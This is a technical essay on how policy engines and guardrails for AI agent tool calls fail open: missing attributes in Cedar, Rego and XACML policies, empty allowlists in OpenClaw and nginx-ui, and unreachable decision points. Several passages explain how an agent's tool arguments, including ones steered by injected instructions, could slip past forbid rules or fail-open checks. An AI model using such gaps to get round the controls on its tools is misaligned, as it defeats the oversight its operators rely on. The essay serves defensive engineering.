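
Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy caused an error, but they objected that an application with 100 working policies might suddenly deny every request because of a fault in the 101st. Cedar instead returns the errors along with its decision, so the application can check them and refuse the request itself. Cedar's source code has an error-handling setting whose only option is to skip a policy that causes an error, and a comment beside it mentions that the developers debated other options.

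The objection is weaker against a compromise in which a permit policy that errors has no effect but a forbid policy that errors denies the request. Cedar checks a policy's scope before its conditions, and the scope cannot cause an error. A faulty forbid policy about refunds would therefore block only refunds, but one that covered every action could still stop the whole application.

### Guards that remove the error but not the gap

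Cedar's `has` operator tests whether an attribute is present, without causing an error if it isn't. Adding it in the obvious place does not fix the refund policy:

```
when { context.input has amount && context.input.amount > 500 }
```

If the call has no amount, this condition is false, so Cedar still allows the refund. The application also no longer receives an error that it could check. The forbid policy has to apply unless the amount is both present and small enough:

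```
unless { context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 500 }
```

One Cloud Please uses this form to repair its network example. As printed, the repaired policy also omits the action and the endpoint, so it would block every request from outside the admin network.

Developers can find unguarded attributes earlier by validating their policies against a schema, which describes the application's data and marks each attribute as required or optional. Cedar's validator reports an error if a policy reads an optional attribute without first testing for it. According to Cutler and colleagues, the validator records that an attribute is available after a `has` test succeeds, but records nothing when a test fails. It would therefore probably reject `!(context.input has amount) || context.input.amount > 500`, even though that condition is correct and can't cause an error. The `unless` form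 avoids this problem.

The validator accepts both the useless guard and the correct one, because neither can cause an error. A developer who adds `has amount &&` to clear a validation error may therefore assume the problem is solved, even though Cedar makes the same decisions as before.

Validation also assumes that requests match the schema. Cedar validates policies separately from evaluating requests, and by default the application must ensure that each request contains every required attribute. If a call omits the required `amount`, a forbid policy that passed validation can still fail. Cedar provides optional functions for checking requests, but a few kinds of error, such as integer overflow, can still occur. A forbid policy with the condition `context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500` would have no effect if the sum were too large to fit in 64 bits.

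Some products make validation optional. In the agent framework Strands, the Cedar component validates policies only if the developer passes it the tool definitions, according to Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*. Without them, the developer finds typing errors only when the agent runs.

### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS applies Cedar to tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A policy engine attached to the agent's gateway decides whether to allow each call. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that every tool becomes a Cedar action and that the call's arguments appear in `context.input`. AWS now calls the policy language Dogwood. It accepts all valid Cedar policies and adds other conditions, such as tests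 of what happened earlier in a session.

What happens to a call that no policy permits depends on the state of the gateway:

| State of the gateway | Result |
|---|---|
| No policy engine | No policy check |
| Engine in `ENFORCE` mode, with or without policies | Deny |
| Engine in `LOG_ONLY` mode, with or without policies | The policies block nothing |

An enforcing policy engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, so deleting the last permit policy cuts the agents off from their tools. Detaching the engine removes all policy restrictions, much as deleting an nftables chain removes its drop policy. The security company Trend Micro has an audit check, *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway*, for gateways without an engine.

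In log-only mode, the gateway takes no action on the engine's decisions, so even a forbid policy blocks nothing. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* gives `ENFORCE` as the default, while the API reference, *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, lists the mode as required. Either way, omitting the field does not turn enforcement off. An administrator can also make one policy log-only while the others remain in force, which withholds a permission if it is a permit policy and lifts a restriction if it is a forbid policy.

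AgentCore builds its Cedar schema from the tools' input descriptions and, according to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, validates each new policy against it. The validator should reject the unguarded refund policy if the tool describes `amount` as optional and the generated schema keeps it optional. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses `has` in its example for optional fields, which suggests that the schema does keep them optional.

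The refund tool in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* lists `amount` as required. If the schema reflects this, the validator should accept the unguarded policy. The policy is then safe only if AgentCore or the tool rejects a call without an amount, which a developer can test with a single request. The tutorial sets its own $1,000 limit in a permit policy, so a call without an amount should be denied there anyway.

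Other AWS examples put the limit in a forbid policy. An example in AWS's *Policy create and update* forbids refunds over $1,000 without checking whether the amount is present. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, one policy permits users to view a model's results and another forbids this when `sensitivity` is `high`. AWS describes high-sensitivity results as "always blocked", but that is true only if every request includes a `sensitivity` value.

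AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after `orderDate`. According to the article, tool inputs come from the language model, which AWS recommends treating as untrusted. If the date is optional and the policy doesn't check that it is present, a model could avoid the time limit by leaving the date out, by mistake or because of instructions hidden in a customer's message.

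A trial in log-only mode might not reveal the gap. AWS counts how many decisions a log-only policy would have changed, and treats a count that stays at zero as evidence that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But a forbid policy that can't be evaluated on calls without an amount also changes none of the decisions on those calls.

AWS's analysis tool is more useful for checking edits because it compares two versions of a policy set and reports, for each action, whether the new version is more permissive. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a second condition to an `unless` clause in a permit policy. The change lets more orders through, although it looks like a restriction, and the tool labels it "More permissive". Microsoft's comparison of agent policies, by contrast, ignores the list of allowed tools.

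### Does an absent attribute simply lead to a deny?

NHI Management Group's *What breaks when MCP annotation policies do not check for missing attributes?* states that Cedar denies a request when an attribute is absent. This is true if the attribute appears in the only policy that could permit the request, but not in the refund example, where the attribute appears only in a forbid policy.

The claim does hold for ToolHive, Stacklok's software for running MCP servers. According to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*, ToolHive adds a rule that treats a Cedar evaluation error as a denial, even if another policy permits the request. This rule stops the refund without an amount. It also creates a version of the problem that Cedar's designers wanted to avoid, because one permit policy that reads a missing attribute can block a call that another permit policy allows.

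Some mistakes in ToolHive cause no error and so bypass this protection. ToolHive converts every number in a tool call to a decimal, and a decimal never equals a whole number in Cedar. A forbid policy with the condition `resource.arg_limit == 10` therefore never applies. ToolHive can also combine tools from several servers into a composite tool. The composite tool doesn't belong to any one server, so a forbid policy for a particular server doesn't match it, even if it calls that server. Stacklok recommends writing such a restriction as a condition on the permit policies instead.

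### The same rule in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. It has no built-in permit and forbid policies. The author defines rules, and the application requests the value of one of them, here `allow`:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  not deny
}

deny if input.amount > 500
```

If the call has no amount, `input.amount` is undefined, meaning it has no value. The comparison with 500 is undefined too, so the `deny` rule does not fire. In Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so `not deny` succeeds and `allow` is true. The default of false doesn't apply, because it is used only when no `allow` rule succeeds. Unlike Cedar, Rego reports no error here that the application could check.

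Reversing the comparison to `deny if not input.amount <= 500` catches a missing amount, because the comparison is undefined, so `not` succeeds and the rule denies the refund. But an explicit null still gets through, because Rego sorts null before every number, which makes `null <= 500` true. Testing for presence with `not input.amount` also misses null, since null counts as a value. It is safer to keep the original deny rule and add `deny if not is_number(input.amount)`, which denies the refund when the amount is missing, null or a string.

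### SecureAuth's different treatment of allow and deny

SecureAuth's gateway for AI agents uses the compromise that Cedar lacks. Its rules' conditions are written in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language that Google designed for such tests. According to SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, when a condition causes an error, the gateway skips an allow rule but still applies a deny rule. A refund without an amount would therefore trigger the deny rule. An earlier version of the page, SecureAuth's *Policies*, gave the same account in one place but elsewhere described skipping any rule with an invalid condition as "fail-closed", which is accurate only for allow rules.

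This treatment matters because new organisations start with a rule that allows everything. Although the gateway denies requests that match no rule, the deny rules may be the only restrictions until somebody removes the initial rule.

SecureAuth advises policy authors to use `has()` to check for a field that some tools lack. In a deny rule, this check can remove a protection, because a missing field then makes the condition false instead of causing an error that denies the call. The table shows what each system does with a refund call that has no amount, if another rule allows refunds. The conditions are in plain words because the syntax varies between systems.

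| The deny rule applies if | Cedar | ToolHive | Rego | SecureAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is over 500 | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| The amount is present and over 500 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The amount is not both present and at most 500 | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

An allow rule's guard can also be too broad. One of SecureAuth's sample conditions, meant to protect a repository's main branch, is true if the call has no `ref` argument or if `ref` is something other than main. If the tool defaults to the main branch when `ref` is missing, an allow rule with this condition permits changes to that branch.

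### XACML's Indeterminate result

XACML, an access control standard first published in 2003, has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule matches, and Indeterminate when evaluation fails.

In XACML, the `MustBePresent` setting for an attribute affects the result when that attribute is missing. If the setting is true, the result is Indeterminate. If it is false, the policy receives an empty collection of values, and the result depends on the function that uses it. A function that extracts exactly one value fails on an empty collection, so the rule is again Indeterminate. A function that tests whether any value exceeds 500 returns false, so a rule that denies refunds over 500 doesn't apply and the refund can go through.

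When the deny rule is Indeterminate and another rule permits the refund, XACML 3.0's deny-overrides method returns `Indeterminate{DP}`, which means that the decision could have been Deny or Permit. Cedar discards this uncertainty, but XACML leaves it for the enforcement point to resolve. A deny-biased enforcement point allows a request only if the result is Permit, so it would refuse the refund, while a permit-biased one refuses only if the result is Deny, so it would allow it. A policy can also use the permit-unless-deny method, which never returns Indeterminate and would permit the refund.

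In XACML, a policy's target specifies which requests the policy covers, and an empty target matches every request. A target can contain lists of alternatives, but XACML's schema requires each list to have at least one entry. This prevents empty lists like the one in Kubernetes' `from` field, which matches every source.

### What the theory asks for

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) call a policy language safe if, under any policy written in it, leaving information out of a request never leads to more access. Preventing undue access in a safe language requires only that requests contain nothing false, while in an unsafe one they must also be complete. Cedar fails this test with the original refund policies, because it allows a refund with no amount but denies the same refund with an amount of 700. AWS's identity policies can also fail it when a deny statement tests a key that the request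 lacks.

Safety is demanding because it must hold for every policy an author could write in the language. A language fails if it lets an author permit a request because an attribute is absent. Cedar fails because its `has` operator lets an author write a policy that permits refunds only when they have no amount. For such languages, checking individual policies is more realistic. The refund policy with the `unless` guard passes, because a call without an amount gets no more access than one with an amount.

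Safety is much the same property as Crampton and Morisset's monotonicity. They found that XACML doesn't guarantee monotonicity and built an XACML-style model that does. With an agent, an attribute can be missing without anyone hiding it on purpose, because the language model may leave out optional arguments.

Cutler and colleagues proved a different property of Cedar's validator, that a valid policy won't cause most kinds of error when requests match the schema. The refund policy with the useless guard has that guarantee, but it still gives more access to a call with less information.

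### MCP annotations whose defaults a policy may not see

Sometimes an absent attribute has an official default, but the policy engine doesn't receive it. MCP servers can attach annotations to their tools, which are hints about how each tool behaves. The protocol's specification gives a default for each hint:

| Hint | Default | What the default means |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool may change data |
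| `destructiveHint` | True | The changes may be destructive |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating a call may have further effects |
| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool may interact with outside systems |

These defaults treat a tool without annotations as dangerous. The specification also warns clients not to rely on annotations from servers they don't trust, since a server could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

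In ToolHive, an annotation becomes a Cedar attribute only if the server sets it, so the specification's defaults don't apply in policies. Suppose one policy permits every tool and another forbids destructive ones, with the condition `resource has destructiveHint && resource.destructiveHint == true`. A tool called `delete_records` has no annotations. It counts as destructive by the specification's default, but the condition is false, so ToolHive allows the call. The condition follows Stacklok's advice to test for an annotation before reading it. Without that test, the missing annotation would have caused an error and ToolHive would have denied the call.

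A forbid policy that matches the specification's defaults looks like this:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
unless {
  (resource has readOnlyHint && resource.readOnlyHint == true) ||
  (resource has destructiveHint && resource.destructiveHint == false)
};
```

The policy includes the `readOnlyHint` line because `destructiveHint` is meaningful only for tools that can change data. It blocks every tool without annotations, including harmless ones, and Stacklok notes that not all servers set annotations. NHI Management Group suggests requiring them before anyone can publish a tool to a registry, so that fewer tools would lack them.

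A gateway could instead fill in the specification's defaults before evaluating any policy. The simple condition `resource.destructiveHint == true` would then work as its author expects. But a policy could no longer distinguish a tool that its server has marked as destructive from one that nobody has classified. An administrator might want to block the first but require human approval for calls to the second.

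## Empty-allowlist vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and nginx-ui, 2026

Cline and Agent Assembly document that an empty list permits everything. In 2026, researchers reported similar behaviour in other agent products as a security flaw, and the developers released fixes. Most of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies a vulnerability in public databases, and a severity score out of 10 under the CVSS standard.

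Several of these vulnerabilities were in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people instruct through chat services. A separate plugin connects OpenClaw to each service and checks who sent a message before the agent acts on it. The administrator sets the check for direct messages with `dmPolicy`. With `allowlist`, the agent acts only on messages from listed senders. With `pairing`, a stranger receives a code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the request.

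### An empty sender list in BlueBubbles

The BlueBubbles plugin connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage and keeps its permitted senders in a list called `allowFrom`. Before version 2026.2.22, strangers could get past either of the plugin's two sender checks if that list was empty or absent, according to OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory on CVE-2026-22170. The plugin relied on a shared helper function that returned true for an empty list.

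The table shows what happened to a stranger's message before and after the fix.

| `dmPolicy` | `allowFrom` | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pairing` | Someone else's number | Pairing code | Pairing code |
| `pairing` | `[]` | Reached the agent | Pairing code |
| `allowlist` | Someone else's number | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | `[]` | Reached the agent | Blocked |
| Either | `["*"]` | Reached the agent | Reaches the agent |

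Because `pairing` is the default, an administrator who set neither field could end up with an agent that answered anyone who could message its account. The plugin treated every sender as already approved, so it never started pairing.

At least some of OpenClaw's developers knew how the helper worked. Comments in the existing tests read "empty allowFrom = allow all", and those tests put an unrelated number in the list so that pairing would start. OpenClaw's repair, *fix(security): fail closed parsed chat allowlist*, changes `true` to `false` in the helper and deletes the comments.

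It also adds tests that use an empty list. The agent must not reply under either `allowlist` or `pairing`, and the plugin must start pairing only under `pairing`. A stranger's reaction to a message, such as a thumbs-up, must not reach the agent. Another test checks that `["*"]` still allows everyone. None of the new tests omits `allowFrom`, although the advisory covers an absent list as well as an empty one.

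### A new plugin with the same mistake

Version 2026.2.22 also added a plugin for Synology Chat, a workplace messaging service, according to OpenClaw's release notes. The plugin had the same flaw that the release removed from BlueBubbles. Its default policy was `allowlist`, but it let every sender through if its list, `allowedUserIds`, was empty or absent, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GW85-XP4Q-5GP9* (2026).

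The Synology Chat plugin must have checked its list with separate code, since the shared helper already rejected empty lists in that release. Fixing the helper therefore had no effect on the plugin, and the new BlueBubbles tests did not cover it. OpenClaw fixed the plugin two versions later, in 2026.2.24. A test that gives every plugin an empty allowlist and then sends it a message from a stranger could have caught the mistake before release, if the new plugin had been included in the test.

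### A revocation that Tlon could undo

The plugin for Tlon, another messaging service, had a different flaw (CVE-2026-35649). It treated an empty list set by an administrator as unset, which matters because the plugin combines settings from more than one place.

Suppose the configuration file permits Alice and Bob, and an administrator later revokes their access by saving an empty list in the plugin's settings. The plugin could ignore the empty list and go back to the one in the file, which would restore access to Alice and Bob but not give it to anyone else. According to GCVE's *GHSA-PW7H-9G6P-C378* (2026), this could happen silently.

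A strict helper can't prevent this, because the plugin combines the settings before the helper checks the list. By then the list contains Alice and Bob, so the helper correctly lets them in. To respect the revocation when it combines the settings, the plugin has to distinguish an absent list, which should leave the file's list in force, from an empty one, which should replace it. Since version 2026.3.22, the plugin has denied everyone when the list is explicitly empty, and a regression test covers this case.

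The code that transfers settings from the file when OpenClaw starts still had the same mistake. In version 2026.3.28, it treated an empty list as missing, so a restart could restore revoked settings, according to OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc*. OpenClaw fixed this in 2026.3.31.

### Other OpenClaw plugins, and lists that blocked too much

Two more plugins needed similar repairs. In the Microsoft Teams plugin, an administrator could restrict the agent to certain teams or channels but leave `groupAllowFrom`, the list of permitted senders, empty. Before version 2026.3.8, this let unauthorised senders get past the check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34506* (2026), which rates the flaw 2.3 (low).

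The Twitch plugin used to skip its allowlist check when the list was absent or empty. OpenClaw's *Integrations*, a set of code changes, makes an empty list block everyone, but an absent one still skips the check, which is the split reading. The new code tests whether the list is `undefined`, JavaScript's value for an absent field. A null is not `undefined`, so the code would fail when counting the entries, unless earlier validation had rejected the null.

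In the plugin for Feishu, a workplace messaging service, an unintended empty allowlist also caused problems by blocking commands in group chats. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this by using the plugin's general sender list when a group has no list of its own.

OpenClaw also has a `doctor` command that checks a configuration for problems. *fix(doctor): detect groupPolicy=allowlist with empty groupAllowFrom (#28477)* adds a warning for groups that use the `allowlist` policy without listing any senders. The warning is useful because, under the strict default, the agent ignores every message in these groups and looks much like one that has stopped working.

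### How serious the OpenClaw flaws were

OpenClaw's maintainers rated these flaws as less severe than outside organisations did. VulnCheck is a security company that assigns CVE numbers and scores, and NVD is the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

| Plugin | OpenClaw's rating | Outside scores |
|---|---|---|
| BlueBubbles | Medium (5.3) | VulnCheck 6.3 |
| Synology Chat | Medium | VulnCheck 8.3 and 8.6, NVD 9.8 |
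| Tlon | Low | VulnCheck 6.3 |

The outside scores come from VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22 BlueBubbles*, the Synology Chat record on GCVE (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* (2026). VulnCheck gave the Synology Chat vulnerability two scores, one for each version of CVSS it used.

The ratings for Synology Chat differ because the raters made different assumptions. OpenClaw assumed that an attacker would need some existing access and could do only limited damage. VulnCheck assumed that an attacker would need no existing access and could make serious unauthorised changes. NVD also assumed a complete loss of confidentiality and availability. The possible damage depends largely on the agent's tools, since a stranger can do far more through an agent that runs shell commands than through one that only answers questions.

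OpenClaw's lower ratings seem reasonable for typical personal use. BlueBubbles and Synology Chat are optional plugins, and an attack requires that a stranger can message the account. In a typical BlueBubbles setup, the Apple account belongs to one person and few strangers can reach it. According to the advisory, the risk is higher if the account is publicly reachable or the agent has broad permissions. A medium rating probably understates the danger when both are true. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the Synology Chat flaw in March 2026, it recorded no exploitation.

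### An nginx-ui endpoint with only an address check

nginx-ui is a web interface for managing nginx, a widely used web server. It can also act as an MCP server, which lets an AI agent change nginx's configuration. This part of nginx-ui has two endpoints, or addresses to which a client can send requests. A client opens a connection through `/mcp` and sends tool calls to `/mcp_message`.

In vulnerable versions of nginx-ui, `/mcp` checked the caller's credentials and network address, but `/mcp_message` checked only the address. The list of permitted addresses was empty by default, and nginx-ui allowed every address when the list was empty. According to GCVE's *GHSA-H6C2-X2M2-MWHF* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory on CVE-2026-33032, any attacker on the network could therefore use all the tools and take over nginx. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, counted 12 tools, including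 seven that could change or restart the server.

The missing authentication also resulted from an omission. nginx-ui's code specifies the checks for each endpoint separately, so if a developer leaves out the authentication check, that endpoint accepts callers without credentials.

According to the code in the advisory, the address check also let a request through if nginx-ui had no address for the caller, even when the list had entries. A missing address therefore had the same effect as a missing list.

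### Separating the missing authentication from the default

Either of two changes would have protected a default installation from outsiders. The table shows who could call the tools through `/mcp_message` under each combination of these changes. It omits callers without a known address. Requests from the server's own machine always pass the address check.

| | Empty list allows everyone | Empty list allows only the server itself |
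|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone who can reach the server | Any program on the server |
| Authentication | Anyone with valid credentials | Programs on the server with valid credentials |

The vulnerable versions correspond to the top left cell. The more serious mistake was the missing authentication, which is how the CVE record classifies the flaw. Many servers safely accept logins from any address, so the permissive list would have mattered much less if the endpoint had checked credentials.

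The default still determined how many installations were open to outsiders. With an empty list, the missing authentication exposed the tools to everyone who could reach the server, whereas a list of two trusted addresses would have limited the exposure mainly to callers from those addresses. SC Media reported that users who could not update immediately could add trusted hosts to the list as a temporary measure.

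The developers fixed the flaw by adding the authentication check to `/mcp_message`. The advisory also suggested that an unconfigured list should deny everyone, but the fix did not include that change. It would have required anyone connecting an agent from another computer to add that computer's address to the list first.

The regression test sets the address list to nil and sends both endpoints a request without credentials, which each must refuse. Because an empty list allows every address, the request reaches the authentication check. If the developers later made an empty list deny everyone, the address check might refuse the request first, and the test could pass even if somebody had removed the authentication again. The test would then need to send its request from a listed address to reach the authentication check.

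### Affected versions, exposure and exploitation

The official GCVE record (2026) scores the nginx-ui flaw 9.8 and lists all versions up to 2.3.5 as affected. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026) also lists versions before 2.3.6. However, Pluto Security checked the source code and found the fix in 2.3.4, released on 15 March. Because of this discrepancy, the security company Rapid7 (2026) recommended 2.3.6, the latest version at the time.

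An error in a vulnerability database can also leave users exposed. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026) listed only versions up to 1.99 as affected and stated that no solution was available. A scanner relying on this range could miss a vulnerable copy of version 2.3.3.

Pluto Security used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 2,689 nginx-ui installations on the public internet. The search identified them by the program's icon, so it did not show how many ran a vulnerable version. It also missed installations on private networks, which an attacker inside the network might reach.

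Unlike the Synology Chat flaw, this one has confirmed exploitation. VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 April, and the Singapore agency warned of active exploitation four days later. Neither the agency nor Pluto Security says how many victims there were. The 9.8 score and the attacks are strong evidence that an unauthenticated endpoint is dangerous, but they don't measure how dangerous an empty address list would be by itself.

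### An empty secret in Network-AI

Network-AI, a program that coordinates several agents, had a similar problem. Its MCP server reads a shared secret, or password, from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to the program. If the variable was missing, Network-AI used an empty string as the secret, and its authorisation check accepted every request when the secret was empty.

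The first advisory, for CVE-2026-46701, also covered a flaw that let other websites call the server through a user's browser. Version 5.4.5 fixed that flaw but left the empty secret in place. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48814 Detail* (2026), versions up to 5.7.1 still let callers other than browsers use all 22 tools without credentials. These included tools for changing settings and starting agents. If an administrator made the server available to other computers without setting a secret, the server printed a warning but still started.

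OSV's *CVE-2026-48814* (2026) gives the remaining flaw a score of 9.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-46701* (2026) gives the original 7.6. The score rose even though the first fix had removed one way to attack the server. The original score is for an attack that requires a user to do something, such as visit a malicious website, while the later score is for an attack that involves no user. The later attack requires another way to reach the server, so the higher score doesn't mean that the first fix made users less safe.

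The follow-up advisory, which Corgea's *Network-AI* reproduces, recommended that the server either refuse to start without a secret, as the first advisory had proposed, or deny every request when the secret was empty. Refusing to start is probably better because the administrator learns about the missing secret immediately. If the server started and denied every request, the administrator might waste time looking for a mistake in the client's password. NVD lists the flaw as fixed in version 5.7.2.

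## When the policy check returns no answer

If a policy has no rule for a tool, the decision point replies with the policy's default effect. But when the decision point has crashed or takes too long, the enforcement point has to run the call or refuse it without a reply. The default effect doesn't apply in that case, because nothing has evaluated the policy.

Suppose a policy permits `read_file`, forbids `run_shell`, has no rule for `send_email` and denies by default:

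| Tool | Decision point replies | No reply, fail closed | No reply, fail open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| `send_email` | Refused | Refused | Runs |
| `run_shell` | Refused | Refused | Runs |

Failing open lifts the explicit ban on the shell as well as the default deny.

One setting can cover every failure of this kind. For Kubernetes webhooks, that setting is `failurePolicy`, whose default changed from permissive to strict. Without such a setting, the outcome depends on the error handling a programmer wrote for each check.

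### Missing checks in 40 agent systems

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. In some, the model judges whether an action is allowed. In others, it chooses a tool, writes code or summarises a conversation.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so reading the code shows only which checks exist. To find the missing ones, the researchers divided the work among four AI agents:

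1. A specification agent read the code and described what the model call had to achieve, but not how the code achieved it.
2. A derivation agent saw only that description and listed the constraints that the call needed.
3. An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that it enforced.
4. A comparison agent matched the two lists.

Human reviewers checked every step, either in full or on a sample. The code did not fully meet 1,697 (63%) of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed.

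The researchers classified 146 of these gaps, in 30 of the 40 systems, as fail-open handling. The program should have rejected an invalid reply or a failed request, but it substituted a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. In 130 gaps across all types, the code permitted exactly what the constraint forbade, and 57 of these (44%) were fail-open handling.

Weng and colleagues use "fail-open" more broadly than is usual in access control, so not all of the 146 cases are guardrails that let forbidden actions through. In one of their examples, from a system called JARVIS, the program makes no tool call if the reply doesn't contain a "yes", so the default restricts the agent.

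STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a guardrail-like gate that asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The gate requests a reply of "Yes." or "No." but approves the topic unless the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. If the same code raises an exception, the gate rejects the topic.

Among the constraints these systems applied after a model call, Weng and colleagues found 479 that handled errors or retried the call, but only 114 that compared a value with a permitted list or range. Code written to keep an agent running will tend to replace a failure with something usable, which is dangerous when a permission check fails.

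### Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has an optional enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. In the version that Weng and colleagues analysed, if a tool had no policy, the enforcer judged the call against an empty one, so the model had no rule that the call could break.

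The enforcer's code could finish in six ways, and five of them allowed the call. It allowed the call if the model's reply was empty or the code could not parse it, and also if the request to the model failed. The code could block a call only when it could parse the reply.

Two later guards in Gemini CLI block the call when a checker reports an error. Neither ever fired, because the enforcer had already converted each error into an "allow" that looked the same as a real approval.

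Gemini CLI's settings reference describes a feature that matches the enforcer, `security.enableConseca`, which defaults to `false`. Most users were therefore probably unaffected, but those who turned it on wanted extra protection and may have relied on it.

Gemini CLI's ordinary policy engine, which uses written rules, can also run without an administrator's policies. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the engine ignores policies in the standard system folder if the folder fails a security check, for example because non-administrators can write to it. Without this check, a user could add a rule that permits everything. But if an administrator sets the folder's permissions incorrectly, the engine ignores the deny rules too, and the agent continues with the remaining policies.

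A program can also receive an answer and not use it. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carried out the agent's actions never read the decision.

### How many of the 146 cases an attacker could use

Weng and colleagues also tested which gaps were exploitable, meaning that a harmful value from the model could reach code that would act on it. Of the 146 cases of fail-open handling, 23 (16%) met this test. Correcting the error handling would have narrowed one of these 23 attacks and had no effect on the other 22.

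The results were very different when the program ran actions without checking that they were among those offered to the model. Of 26 exploitable gaps of this type, adding the check would have stopped the attack in 19 and narrowed it in four. The results probably differ because an attacker who can influence a model's reply usually wants a well-formed reply with harmful content, which never reaches the error handling.

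This is good evidence against treating all 146 cases as security holes, but it leaves out two situations that matter for guardrails. The researchers excluded any gap that needed a non-default configuration, which presumably rules out Gemini CLI's optional enforcer. They also counted only cases where the harmful value came from an attacker or a model's mistake, so the test didn't cover a simple outage of the model service.

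### Oathpost's two fail modes

Oathpost, which Animesh Shaw built and describes in *No Decision Without a Record*, checks agents' tool calls against a policy. Its decision point saves a record of each decision in a database before replying, and returns an error if it can't. After an error, a client library in the agent applies the fail mode of the agent's role. In `closed` mode, it refuses the call. In `open_with_alert` mode, it writes a marker to a local journal and runs the call.

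The fail mode defaults to `open_with_alert`. A separate setting, `enforce`, makes the policy's decisions binding. If an administrator sets a role to `enforce` but leaves out the fail mode, the agent still runs forbidden calls whenever the decision point is down. Oathpost's documentation recommends the `closed` fail mode for every enforcing role.

The client library gets each role's fail mode from the decision point and keeps a copy, so even this setting depends on an earlier successful connection. A role can make its organisation's default stricter but not looser. If the organisation chooses `closed`, a role that omits the field is also closed, and no role can be set to open. Microsoft's agent policy specification, by contrast, lets a subfolder loosen the default.

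### Seventy runs with injected faults

Shaw tested the decision point in 70 runs, each 75 seconds long with about 30 requests a second. There were 13 types of fault and a control without a fault, with five runs of each. Most faults lasted 20 seconds. The table shows the totals for some of them:

| Fault | Requests | Decision | Error | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
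| Database killed | 11,139 | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 |
| Policy engine killed | 11,139 | 8,304 | 2,835 | 0 |
| Record storage full | 11,139 | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times | 11,139 | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 |
| All 70 runs | 155,946 | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 |

Every decision a client received was in the record. Once a fault ended, service usually returned within a second, and within five seconds in the slowest runs.

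A check can also fail to return an answer when nothing has crashed. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between the decision point and its database, only 354 of the 2,882 requests sent during the delay received a decision. Oathpost's client library waits two seconds for a decision, and across all runs, 4,548 decisions took longer than that. In `open_with_alert` mode, those calls would already have run by the time the decision arrived, so a late denial could not have stopped them.

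Shaw also ran 17,810 tool calls through the client library while killing the database, the decision point or the store that holds call counters. No call by an enforcing role in `closed` mode ran without a recorded approval.

Recording each decision before replying limits how many decisions the system can handle. With 99% of replies arriving within half a second, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second across five repetitions, which ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. Each new record has to wait for the previous one from the same organisation, so four organisations together completed about three times as many decisions as one. The limit comes mainly from keeping a complete record, which a system doesn't need in order to fail closed.

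All the measurements come from one laptop that was also in ordinary use, with no real network between the components. A production server's capacity could be quite different. Shaw injected one fault at a time, did not test a power cut, and wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked the records. The workload contained no call that an enforcing role should have been denied, so the tests show that `closed` mode worked under these faults, but not how many harmful calls `open_with_alert` would let through.

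### When Claude Code cannot fetch its settings

Claude Code faces the same choice when an organisation delivers its policy from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code fetches these settings at startup and checks for updates every hour. According to Anthropic, what happens after a failed fetch normally depends on whether the computer has a copy from an earlier one:

| Situation | Default | With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` |
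|---|---|---|
| Startup fetch fails, cached copy exists | Starts with the cached settings | Exits |
| Startup fetch fails, no cached copy | Starts without the server's settings | Exits, if the option is set on the computer |
| Hourly update fails | Session continues | Session continues |

Claude Code warns the user in interactive sessions when it starts with cached settings or none. Managed settings that the organisation has installed on the computer itself still apply. Even when the fetch succeeds, a first session may run briefly without the restrictions before the settings arrive.

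`forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code wait at startup for fresh settings and exit if it can't get them. If the option comes only from Anthropic's servers, a new computer doesn't have it until the first successful fetch, so an administrator who wants to cover the first launch has to install it on the computer. The option has no effect on sessions that don't fetch server settings, such as those that use certain other cloud providers.

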